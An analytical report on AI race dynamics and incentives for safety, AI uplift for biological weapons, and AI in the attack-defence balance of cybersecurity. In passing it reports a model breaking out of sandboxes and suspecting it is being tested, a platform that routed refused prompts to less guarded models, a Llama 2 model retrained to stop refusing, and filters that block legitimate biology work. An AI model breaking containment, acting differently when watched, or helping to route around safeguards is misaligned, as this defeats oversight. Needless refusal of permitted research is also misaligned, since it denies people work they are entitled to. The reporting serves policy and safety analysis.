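The teams in this model choose once and cannot respond to one another. If its result applied generally, public benchmarks that show how close rival AI systems are would be a hazard, and so would much of the openness that advocates of common guardrails want. But a more recent model shows that the value of information changes when teams can respond.

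### More firms, more speed

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, studied how firms divide limited resources between speed and safety when developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. They found that when more firms share the same total resources, more goes to speed and less to safety. AGI then arrives sooner, and its arrival is more likely to end in catastrophe.

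They also found a critical market size above which a firm should expect to lose rather than gain from achieving AGI, yet firms race anyway. Dziuda explained why to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This would explain how the heads of AI companies can sincerely warn of disaster while spending billions to go faster.

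Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that it reduces the danger below the critical market size and increases it above that size. When there are few firms, they can use the extra resources to improve safety as well as speed. A limit on computing power, a popular proposal for slowing a race, could therefore make a small industry less safe.

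The November 2026 paper by Gan, which also examined the White House Accord, models this kind of race numerically. It covers a "takeoff period" from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. Going slower gives safety research time to catch up, and a catastrophe at any lab wipes out every lab's stake. But a lab that arrives early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, and it considers only its own share of the damage its speed might do.

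| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule, delayed by at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs under a common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

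The common rule sets the same research share for every lab, at the level that is best for the labs jointly. Under this rule, labs accept another month of delay for quite a small reduction in danger. A racing lab accepts the same delay only if the reduction is 33 times as large.

The direction of this result is easier to believe than its size, because the inputs illustrate a scenario and are not estimates. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the competition so that three labs would spend half their computing power on research. If the 75% is replaced with 25%, the common rule still reduces the danger to about 4%, but the gap between racing and coordination shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. If it is below about 12%, no strength of competition reproduces the assumed race. Surveys of AI researchers have found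 median estimates of 5% to 10%, though those do not assume a full-speed takeoff, which should make catastrophe more likely.

Companies already favour remedies meant to improve safety work. In one result, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54% when every lab raises the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, because the labs use some of the extra safety to go faster. The audits in the White House Accord might similarly improve safety work, but they would not slow the race.

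Restraint by a single lab also does little. If one of the three slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the danger falls to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. UChicago Harris gives a more hopeful account of the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which rivals respond to a believable promise of caution by slowing down too. In Gan's model, small steps towards restraint by one lab make the others slow down if the prize is large compared with what a lab keeps without winning it, and speed up if the prize is comparatively small. It is hard to say in advance which of these responses describes the real industry.

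If every lab published its findings on capabilities immediately, no lab could get ahead, and Gan calculates that they would all slow to the coordinated pace. Developers would be more careful, which would reduce the risk of losing control of AI. But for weaponised AI, the policy would do more harm than good, because full and immediate publication is also the fastest way to put a dangerous capability in everyone's hands. Gan's model does not include this harm because it leaves out foreign rivals and covers only loss of control.

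### When a shared danger stops the race

If a catastrophe would destroy companies' profits too, self-interest might be enough to make them slow down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) worked out when it would be enough.

In their model, two firms can change how fast they develop AI at any time, from a complete pause to a flat-out race. Safety research advances at a steady rate, more slowly than a racing firm. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the level that safety research has reached. Once it goes beyond that level, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can strike at any moment. The firms can race or "pace", which means advancing only as fast as safety research does.

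Which they do depends on the size of the danger. Let a be the rate at which a firm's profits grow from its own progress when it races, b the rate at which its rival's progress shrinks them, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of racing speed. In the simplest case, the yearly risk of disaster is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. There are then two thresholds:

- Below (1 − g)(a − b), the firms cannot sustain pacing, because even a race that both join pays better.
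- Above (1 − g)a, racing regardless of the circumstances is no longer a stable strategy, because a firm that is ahead gains by slowing down for a while.

When the risk is between the two thresholds, racing and pacing are both stable. If a = 20% a year, b = 10% and g = 0.5, the thresholds are 5% and 10% a year. At a risk of 7%, each firm will pace if it expects the other to pace and race if it expects the other to race. Both would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about alone. A common rule would be most useful in this range, because each firm would only need assurance that the other will pace.

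Below the lower threshold, the firms in this example would keep racing even at a yearly risk of 4%, which adds up to about one in three over a decade. They count only the loss of their own profits, so a danger that the public would find intolerable can be too small to restrain them. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would find pacing easier if they also cared about the harm to everyone else. Faster safety research also helps, and with g = 0.9 the thresholds fall to 1% and 2%.

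This is also the model in which knowing about a rival's progress helps. Suppose a firm can develop a stronger system in secret and reveals it only on release. The longer the system stays secret, the bigger the lead the firm can build before its rival reacts, and the stronger the temptation to abandon pacing. In the middle range of risk, pacing survives only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see value in outside evaluators who work inside a company and track its unreleased models.

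Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about information because the teams in their model move only once. A team that knows a rival is close is tempted to cut corners, but if the race continues, it can also be deterred because it knows the rival will notice. Real developers face both effects, so an outside check on whether companies are keeping to an agreed pace seems more useful than another public ranking of who is ahead.

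Some theorists doubt that a large enough shared danger will restrain competing developers. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region", in which competition forces firms to invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by it. The disagreement seems to depend on whether one firm's restraint changes anything. A firm has good reason to wait if its rival will wait too, but little reason if the rival would cause the disaster anyway. The paper finds that well-designed private liability can discourage unsafe deployment where the shared danger does not. Liability falls only on the firm that deploys the system, so a firm can avoid it by being careful.

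States may reason in a similar way. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to agree to a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, a government either pauses completely or races with a 15% risk of catastrophe. A frontrunner that knows exactly how much capability it needs may be confident enough to race, but under uncertainty neither side can count on winning.

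The shared-loss reply is weaker for deliberate misuse. If terrorists used one company's model in an attack, the other companies would probably survive, and some might gain its customers. Legal liability and the risk to its reputation would still give that company a reason to be careful, as long as investigators could identify the model. They might not be able to if the attackers ran an altered open-weight model on their own computers. Misuse could therefore kill thousands, or even millions, of people without ruining the industry, because the harm would be too diffuse, or the company responsible, because the harm would be too hard to trace.

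### A race between people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment with real people, whereas models assume that players calculate. Of 471 participants recruited online, 340 completed the experiment. Each played a company developing a technology in competition with one other player.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also immediately earned 2.4 units against a safe opponent and 2 against an unsafe one, while Safe earned 1 and 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and players who tied split the prize.

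A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the task. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Two players who always chose Safe for nine rounds would finish with 59 units each. If both always chose Unsafe, they would have 68 each, but in the 90% group each would face a 90% chance of losing it all. In the 10% group, always choosing Unsafe gave both players a slightly higher expected payoff than always choosing Safe.

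Both predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. Players took practically the same risks when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%, and a separate test of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The regressions and effect sizes suggest somewhat more unsafe play in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, by about a third of a standard deviation, although one caption in the paper states the opposite.

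The clearest pattern came from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about twice as high if the opponent had just chosen it (1.8 to 2.4 times, depending on the statistical model). For a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, doubling the odds means choosing it two-thirds of the time. Players who began with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

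The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, has much weaker support than the finding that players copy a rival's unsafe choices. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). It also did not hold for players who had just chosen Unsafe. In the simplest version, which ignores such differences, players who were ahead were if anything slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

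A more basic limitation is that every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show that people without one would have been more careful. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas a real catastrophe would harm others. This probably made the players more careful than developers whose mistakes fall on other people. On the other hand, a company's lawyers, regulators and staff can object to risks, while the players were anonymous, had only a few units at stake and faced no such objections.

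### What companies have done

Outside the laboratory, competition sometimes rewards care. Customers want AI that doesn't delete their files or leak their secrets, so a reliable model sells better. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts that fierce competition will lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident. Product quality and safety are often hard to separate. But the paper argues that companies neglect research on rare catastrophes, and cites a growing number of reports that leading firms rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities.

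Competition seems to make developers more careful about the failures their customers notice, but it can also lead them to neglect misuse that customers never see, which matters more for weaponised AI. A hospital will pay for an AI system that makes fewer mistakes. It gains almost nothing when the same system refuses to help a stranger weaponise a pathogen, and it may be annoyed when an overcautious filter blocks a legitimate question.

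Industry leaders describe the pressure themselves. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier" so that safety research and institutions could catch up, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. These statements are not evidence that any company has slowed down. In an open letter, more than 1,300 people asked the US government to back international work on the tools that pacing would require. Critics suspect that government intervention would mainly protect the leading companies. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms could want a common constraint without altruism or a plot, because it spares each of them from having to sacrifice safety to keep up with the others.

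The most direct written evidence is a clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs how the company handles its most dangerous capabilities. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, analysed the April 2025 version line by line to identify what it demands, requests, encourages or allows. They found that it lets OpenAI's chief executive deploy systems with more dangerous capabilities, especially if other developers have done so. OpenAI undertook to announce publicly any change it makes under this clause, to judge first that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

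The leader in *Racing to the Precipice* does much the same. It lowers its safety level because of the team behind it, but remains the more careful of the two. The conditions limit the size of any one reduction. They would help less if several companies adopted the same clause, since each could cite the previous company's reduction to justify its own.

The framework provides for systematic evaluation of biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement capabilities. It does not cover whether a model could help to develop lethal autonomous weapons or powerful explosives. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, but the chief executive can reject its advice, subject to oversight by a board committee.

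Coggins and colleagues' conclusion that the framework guarantees no precautions at all depends on a strict standard. They count something as a demand only if nobody can work around it, and almost any voluntary policy would fail that test. They also studied what the document permits, not what OpenAI has done under it. The clause shows that OpenAI expected a rival's conduct to put pressure on its safeguards and prepared a way to relax them in part. Showing that competition had actually made the company less careful would require a case in which it weakened a safeguard and gave a rival's behaviour as the reason.

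## Could wider access to AI let small groups make biological weapons?

Misuse that does little harm to the developer matters most when a few people could do enormous harm with what the developer releases. Biology is the usual example because some pathogens spread by themselves. Unlike a bomb, which destroys only what is near it, a contagious disease released by a small group with little material can kill people on continents the attackers never visited. Nuclear weapons can also kill millions, but making them takes rare materials and large plants that are hard to hide.

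Threats of retaliation are also weak deterrents here. An outbreak may go unnoticed for weeks and may look natural, so a government might never learn whom to punish. Some attackers also expect to die. A contagious pathogen would endanger the attackers' families and supporters, so nearly every group with a political aim has a reason not to use one. That risk would not deter the few people who want mass death, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", and they can be stopped only by denying them the ability to carry out an attack.

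Many biological weapons, such as toxins and anthrax, can kill the people exposed to them but don't spread from person to person the way influenza does. An attack with one of these could be a national disaster, but a global catastrophe would almost certainly require something contagious.

### Attempts, success and severity

The expected number of deaths is the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the deaths from a successful attempt. AI probably affects the number of attempts least, because that depends mainly on motive. Still, someone who once dismissed the idea as too difficult might try if a chatbot made it look feasible. Deaths per successful attempt could rise if AI helped skilled people design something worse than existing pathogens, or fall if it sped up vaccine development.

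Most of the evidence is about an attack's chance of success. Grey and Segerie argue that AI removes bottlenecks, so that one motivated person might do what used to take teams of experts and a lot of money. But an attacker needs written knowledge, hands-on skill, materials and equipment, and enough organisation to keep a secret and carry out a plan. Suppose a group has a 10% chance of getting the planning right, 10% for the laboratory work and 10% for the release. If these chances are independent, its overall chance of success is 0.1%. An AI that made the planning perfect would raise this tenfold, though only to 1%.

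### Knowledge on paper and skill in the laboratory

AI models outscored most experts on written tests some time ago. TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development* explains that each question in the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, presents an experiment, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. When Götting and colleagues introduced the test in 2025, expert virologists averaged 22% on questions matched to their specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%. Claude Opus 4.5, released late that year, scored 48%. Low scores on such tests can understate a model's ability, because it may refuse to answer. SecureBio, which maintains the test, found that two models declined between 35% and 90% of the questions on two related tests.

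Beginners can get much of this knowledge from AI. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. But they did worse than the AI models alone, so they weren't getting the full benefit of the models.

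*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI also helps people with hands-on laboratory work. The study recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions for five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Nobody told the participants which methods or materials to use, and the people who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

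Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). That difference could easily be chance. The AI group showed some signs of an advantage. More of its members succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%, p = 0.059), and they did so about six days sooner. The share of people who reached each intermediate step was also higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical one by 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

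Too few people finished for the trial to settle whether AI helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw without AI, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

The participants' experience helps explain the small effect. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show what healthy cells look like. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got genetic sequences and reagents wrong, errors that a beginner would struggle to notice. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less.

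A real group would face obstacles that the trial's participants did not. The participants were given a fully equipped laboratory, did not need to work in secret, and never had to combine the tasks into one project. But a real group could also spend years on the work, study at home and ask a trained person for help.

### What newer models change

The trial's models are now old. Participants had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks, and developers have released several generations of models since. Better models make mistakes such as wrong sequences and reagents less often. AI agents can also run specialised biological software by themselves, and Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that the combination may have abilities that tests of either alone would miss. The forum, an industry body, helped to fund the trial.

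Manual skill should improve more slowly. A more capable model does not directly improve anyone's manual technique, although it might coach them through a camera. In the trial, 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded a picture. The trial is good evidence that written knowledge was not the only obstacle in 2025. It is weak evidence of how large the effect would be with a model from late 2026, and the upper estimate of 2.62 is certainly not a maximum. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst case.

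The developers' own assessments are more recent and show more concern. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Failing to rule out such help is a much weaker finding than proving that the models provide it.

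Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, places that model above CB-1 but below CB-2, partly because it shared several weaknesses that had kept an earlier model, Mythos 5.1, below CB-2.

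CB-1 matters more for small groups, and several of Anthropic's models have already reached it. This is consistent with the trial, since a model can help at many steps without making success likely. CB-2 mostly concerns well-funded teams, and models are getting close to it. In June 2026 Anthropic called its assessment of Mythos 5 "much less clear" than those of previous models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that by August the company had also updated the threshold for novel weapons, so assessments from before and after the change may not be strictly comparable.

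In November Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 was still below the CB-2 threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results of a trial in which experts used the model to prepare research plans. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for plans prepared with Opus 5.5. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at literature review and computation, but it overrated small variations on existing work and misjudged which technical details mattered.

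Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict but doubted that this kind of testing would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. He also asked what score would have changed Anthropic's mind, a fair question because a threshold that depends on expert judgement can loosen a little with each release. Trials with people are also slow. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the company relies heavily on them, and the newest automated test for CB-2 that its reviewers knew of dated from May. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. This makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

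### When another model will answer

Anthropic has responded by restricting access. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to a weaker model, while vetted organisations can apply to use Mythos 5.2. These restrictions hinder ordinary biologists, and how much they improve safety depends on what other developers do.

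*Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) describes a May 2026 case in which a user asked for help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic's filter blocked the request, but it had come through an intermediary platform that got round the company's regional restrictions. When Claude rejected a prompt, this platform automatically sent it to other models with looser safeguards. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator came back under new identities.

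This was one of five biological cases that Anthropic disclosed in September, and none is evidence about terrorists. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the users were working scientists and that Anthropic wrote in its report that it could not assert that they intended harm. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research* reports that the company suspected each user of either being connected to the government or military of a restricted country or having deliberately hidden their location and identity. The cases also show that safeguards did some good. A researcher planning work on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but filters blocked access to the stronger models, and Anthropic estimated that the weaker ones gave only limited help.

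Open-weight models offer no such control. In 2023 Gopal and colleagues had volunteers pose as attackers and ask both Meta's Llama 2 and a version retrained to stop refusing about obtaining a dangerous virus. The original usually refused, while the retrained version gave some volunteers nearly all the key information. The exercise showed that the safeguard was easy to remove. It did not show how much the model added, because there was no comparison group using only the internet.

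OpenAI tried to measure the added danger before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI considered below its own high-risk level, and only slightly better than existing open models. That result is reassuring, but it may not hold for more capable models. The test is a sensible one for any developer to run, but no shared rule requires it. Meta said in 2025 that it had tested whether Llama 4 helped novices, but it published no figures.

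If open models lag as far behind in biology as they do in general, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos 5 would appear in early 2027. Without common rules, one company's caution therefore only delays wider access to such a model, unless the developers of open models find safeguards that still work after release.

The most promising candidate is to keep hazardous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing documents relevant to biological threats from the training data and then training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Refusal training tends to leave such knowledge in the model, where a little retraining can recover it. These models had never learned it, and they resisted attempts to teach it to them through further training on some 300 million tokens (word fragments) of hazardous text. Filtering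 the data caused no visible loss of other abilities.

The method has gaps. A filtered model can still use hazardous information it is given, for instance through a search tool. These models were tiny by 2026 standards, and a much larger one might work out some of what the filter removed. Filtering also helps little unless nearly every developer of strong open models does it, because an attacker needs only one unfiltered model. Specialised biological design tools are another gap. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that only 3% of the 375 biological AI models it surveyed had any safeguards.

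### The record of past groups

Sceptics reply that a lack of knowledge never held attackers back, and point to Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult. It had thousands of members, including science graduates, as well as its own laboratories and assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. For years the police left it largely alone. In the early 1990s it tried to attack people with botulinum toxin and anthrax, and apparently killed no one. It then turned to sarin, a nerve gas, and killed at least 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Sceptics argue that if a group like this could not make a working biological weapon, a few amateurs with a chatbot have little chance.

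The rest of the record is similar. *How to solve AI biosecurity* describes how the Rajneeshee cult contaminated salad bars in ten Oregon restaurants with salmonella in 1984. About 750 people fell ill and none died. In 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was an army biodefence scientist, who died before standing trial. A lone specialist apparently succeeded where a rich cult had failed, which suggests that expertise matters more than money.

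How far this applies to groups with AI depends on why Aum failed. It used a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax, a mistake that a competent adviser might have caught, and AI can now act as that adviser. Danzig and colleagues' *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), which draws on interviews with imprisoned members, identifies other causes. The cult lacked practical know-how, struggled to spread what it made, and had a rigid hierarchy that supplied money but distorted its leaders' view of their progress. AI would fix these problems less easily. A group with a capable AI might avoid the last one because it could be smaller and have fewer secrets to keep, but it would still need someone who could do the laboratory work.

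A handful of failures also can't establish that the success rate is very low. Ten serious attempts without a success would be statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 26%. And no past group had an AI that could give expert advice at any hour. Most attempts would probably fail, as the sceptics say, but the argument about fragmentation requires only that the chance of one succeeding with a contagious agent goes up.

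People with some training, such as a biology graduate who can handle cells but has never worked with viruses, would probably benefit most from AI. They can ask a model better questions than a novice can, and notice when its answer is wrong. The published laboratory trials have tested novices, so there is least evidence about the group that matters most.

### Screening DNA orders

Screening orders for synthetic DNA is a safeguard that works whichever AI model an attacker uses, because even perfect advice from an AI does not provide the physical material. Laboratories commonly order synthetic DNA from specialist companies, which can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is before shipping. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) urged governments to invest in measures of this general kind, which make a biological attack harder whatever any one developer does.

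Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, who say they account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, have screened orders under shared voluntary rules since 2009. Companies outside the consortium can undercut them by skipping the checks, much as a reckless AI developer can undercut a careful one. A 2024 US framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

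The checks can fail. In a test that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers filled disguised orders for parts of a dangerous virus. AI can also redesign a harmful protein so that its sequence no longer resembles anything on the list. In a Microsoft-led study published in *Science* in 2025, Wittmann and colleagues found that screening software missed many such redesigns. They had privately warned the software's makers months before publishing, so the makers were able to update it. The updated software caught an average of 97% of the versions most likely to work, but only suppliers that installed the update benefited.

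## Who gains when attackers and defenders have the same AI?

Critics of the argument about fragmented development expect defenders to catch up with most AI-assisted attacks, as the makers of DNA-screening software did. If AI helps defenders at least as much as attackers, its spread does not necessarily make catastrophe more likely. Most of the evidence comes from computer security, where attackers and defenders search the same software for the same flaws.

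### How more effort can help either side

Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) measures the balance as the defender's investment divided by the smallest investment that gives an attacker a chosen level of expected success. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome a $1 million defence, the balance is one-third. A higher figure means an easier attack. Some earlier definitions implied that this ratio stays the same however much the two sides spend. The paper shows that it can change when both sides invest more, even if their methods stay the same. For example, half a border wall achieves little because attackers go round it, so a complete wall is worth far more than twice as much.

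Software flaws follow a similar logic. A zero-day is a flaw that an attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose a program has N flaws, and that the attacker finds A of them and the defender D, each at random. The expected number of zero-days is:

A × (N − D)/N

If there are ten flaws and both sides search with equal effort, the attacker has 1.6 zero-days on average when each side finds two flaws, 2.5 when each finds five, 0.9 when each finds nine, and none when each finds all ten. Better search tools therefore help the attacker until each side can find half the flaws, and help the defender after that.

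The formula assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. But two teams using the same AI model will probably find many of the same flaws, and the defender can fix any flaw that both find. Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate that this overlap favours the defender, which is a reason to give defenders whatever model the attackers have.

Real defenders have a harder task than the formula implies, because an attacker may need only one flaw. In a system with 1,000 flaws, an attacker would still have about ten zero-days if each side found 99% of them. New code also adds flaws, so defenders have to find them faster than programmers introduce them. In the formula, a flaw counts as harmless once the defender has found it, but defenders also have to repair it. If a defender finds 90 of 100 flaws but repairs only half of those, 55 remain open instead of 10.

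The balance shifts towards defence only if defenders can eventually cover every line of attack, and against some weapons they probably can't. Suppose a warship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting. On average, one missile in a salvo of ten gets through, and a hundred in a salvo of a thousand. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever stop them all by firing more interceptors, because the interceptors would get in one another's way. If so, adding missiles on both sides would help the attacker. The outcome is harder to predict for drone swarms, because defending drones could hover, coordinate and destroy several attackers each.

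### The adversarial discount

Attackers also adapt to the defences they meet. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models a contest in which an attacker's investment in AI both strengthens attacks and makes the defender's AI less effective. For example, the attacker works on evasion if the defender is good at detecting intruders, or sets off too many alarms to sort if the defender is good at sorting them. The "discount" is the share of the defence's effectiveness lost this way.

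Bono then compares what each side gains from one more unit of AI. The "arms race ratio", R, is the rise in the chance of a breach from the attacker's extra unit, divided by the fall from the defender's. Above 1, the attacker's extra unit has the larger effect. Before either side has invested,

R = αN^ρ / (δs[1 + γ(N − 1)])

where:

- α is how much AI adds to the potency of an attack
- N is the number of surfaces, meaning separate places to attack, such as email, laptops and cloud servers
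- δ is how effective the defender's AI is
- s is how much warning information the defender can process
- γ, from 0 to 1, is how far a warning on one surface improves detection on the others
- ρ, from 0 to 1, is how thinly the defender's attention spreads as surfaces are added (at 1, a fixed team divides its time equally among them)

If α = 1, δs = 2 and ρ = 1, the formula gives these values of R:

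| Surfaces | No shared warnings (γ = 0) | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | Fully shared (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.6 | 0.91 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

A defender with a two-to-one advantage on one attack surface has a fifty-to-one disadvantage across a hundred if it never connects the warnings from them. Sharing all the warnings restores the two-to-one advantage.

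R also rises as the defender invests, because the attacker then has more defences to erode. A defender's own spending can therefore push R from below 1 to above 1. The spending may still be worthwhile, since R measures only the effect of the next unit on each side, and each side's costs matter too.

Defenders can use AI to attack their own systems and fix the weaknesses they find. Bono expects this to shrink the discount without removing it. An attacker can change methods immediately, but a defender has to make repairs without breaking systems that people are using.

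Organisations share too few warnings about attacks, because a bank that reports one helps hospitals and rival banks but gets only a small part of the benefit. They may also spend too much on private defences that just divert attackers to other organisations. Bono argues for this by analogy and does not derive it from the model. If it is right, fragmentation weakens defence directly, because American and Chinese organisations have even less reason to warn one another than two American banks do.

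The model has no measured values for its six quantities, and it treats sharing warnings as free. It counts every breach equally, whether the attacker steals a mailing list or shuts down a power grid. It also does not account for attacks through a supplier. When an attacker corrupts software that thousands of companies install automatically, shared warnings can help them only after the attacker is inside.

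### Software flaws in 2026

By 13 November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 software flaws published that year, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). Another count had reached 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in the whole of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Some of it comes from organisations cataloguing older flaws, according to *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (Help Net Security, 2026).

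Software makers are finding many of these flaws themselves. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) reports that one summer update to Google's Chrome browser fixed 433 flaws, 401 of them found internally by Google, compared with 11 in the equivalent update a year earlier. Mozilla used Anthropic's models to find and fix 271 bugs for one release of Firefox. Companies like these may already be on the part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve where more searching helps the defender.

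Attackers exploit a stable share of published flaws, about 1.4%. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found nearly the same rate among flaws discovered with AI's help, with 14 of 1,061 exploited. Of the exploited flaws VulnCheck recorded in the first half of 2026, 23% showed signs of exploitation on or before the day they were published, down from 29% in 2025. This share is the best available sign of who finds flaws first, and its fall favours defenders. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) reports that Patrick Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher behind these figures, concluded that frontier models are for now more likely to help defenders than attackers.

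If the number of recorded flaws doubles and the share that is exploited stays the same, the number of exploited flaws also doubles. VulnCheck identified nearly 500 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. By mid-November it had added 1,363 to its catalogue for the year, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). If the two figures are comparable, the monthly rate more than doubled after June. Some of the additions may reflect better detection, but the most reassuring analyses date from July or earlier and could not have captured such a rise.

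Attackers are also getting faster. VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. An analyst at Recorded Future, another security firm, told Bloomberg that the average had fallen from 72 hours to 24. The firms are evidently measuring different things, but both report a decline. Google has also reported an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes was the first it had seen developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, but *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says Google's discovery of the exploit may have prevented this.

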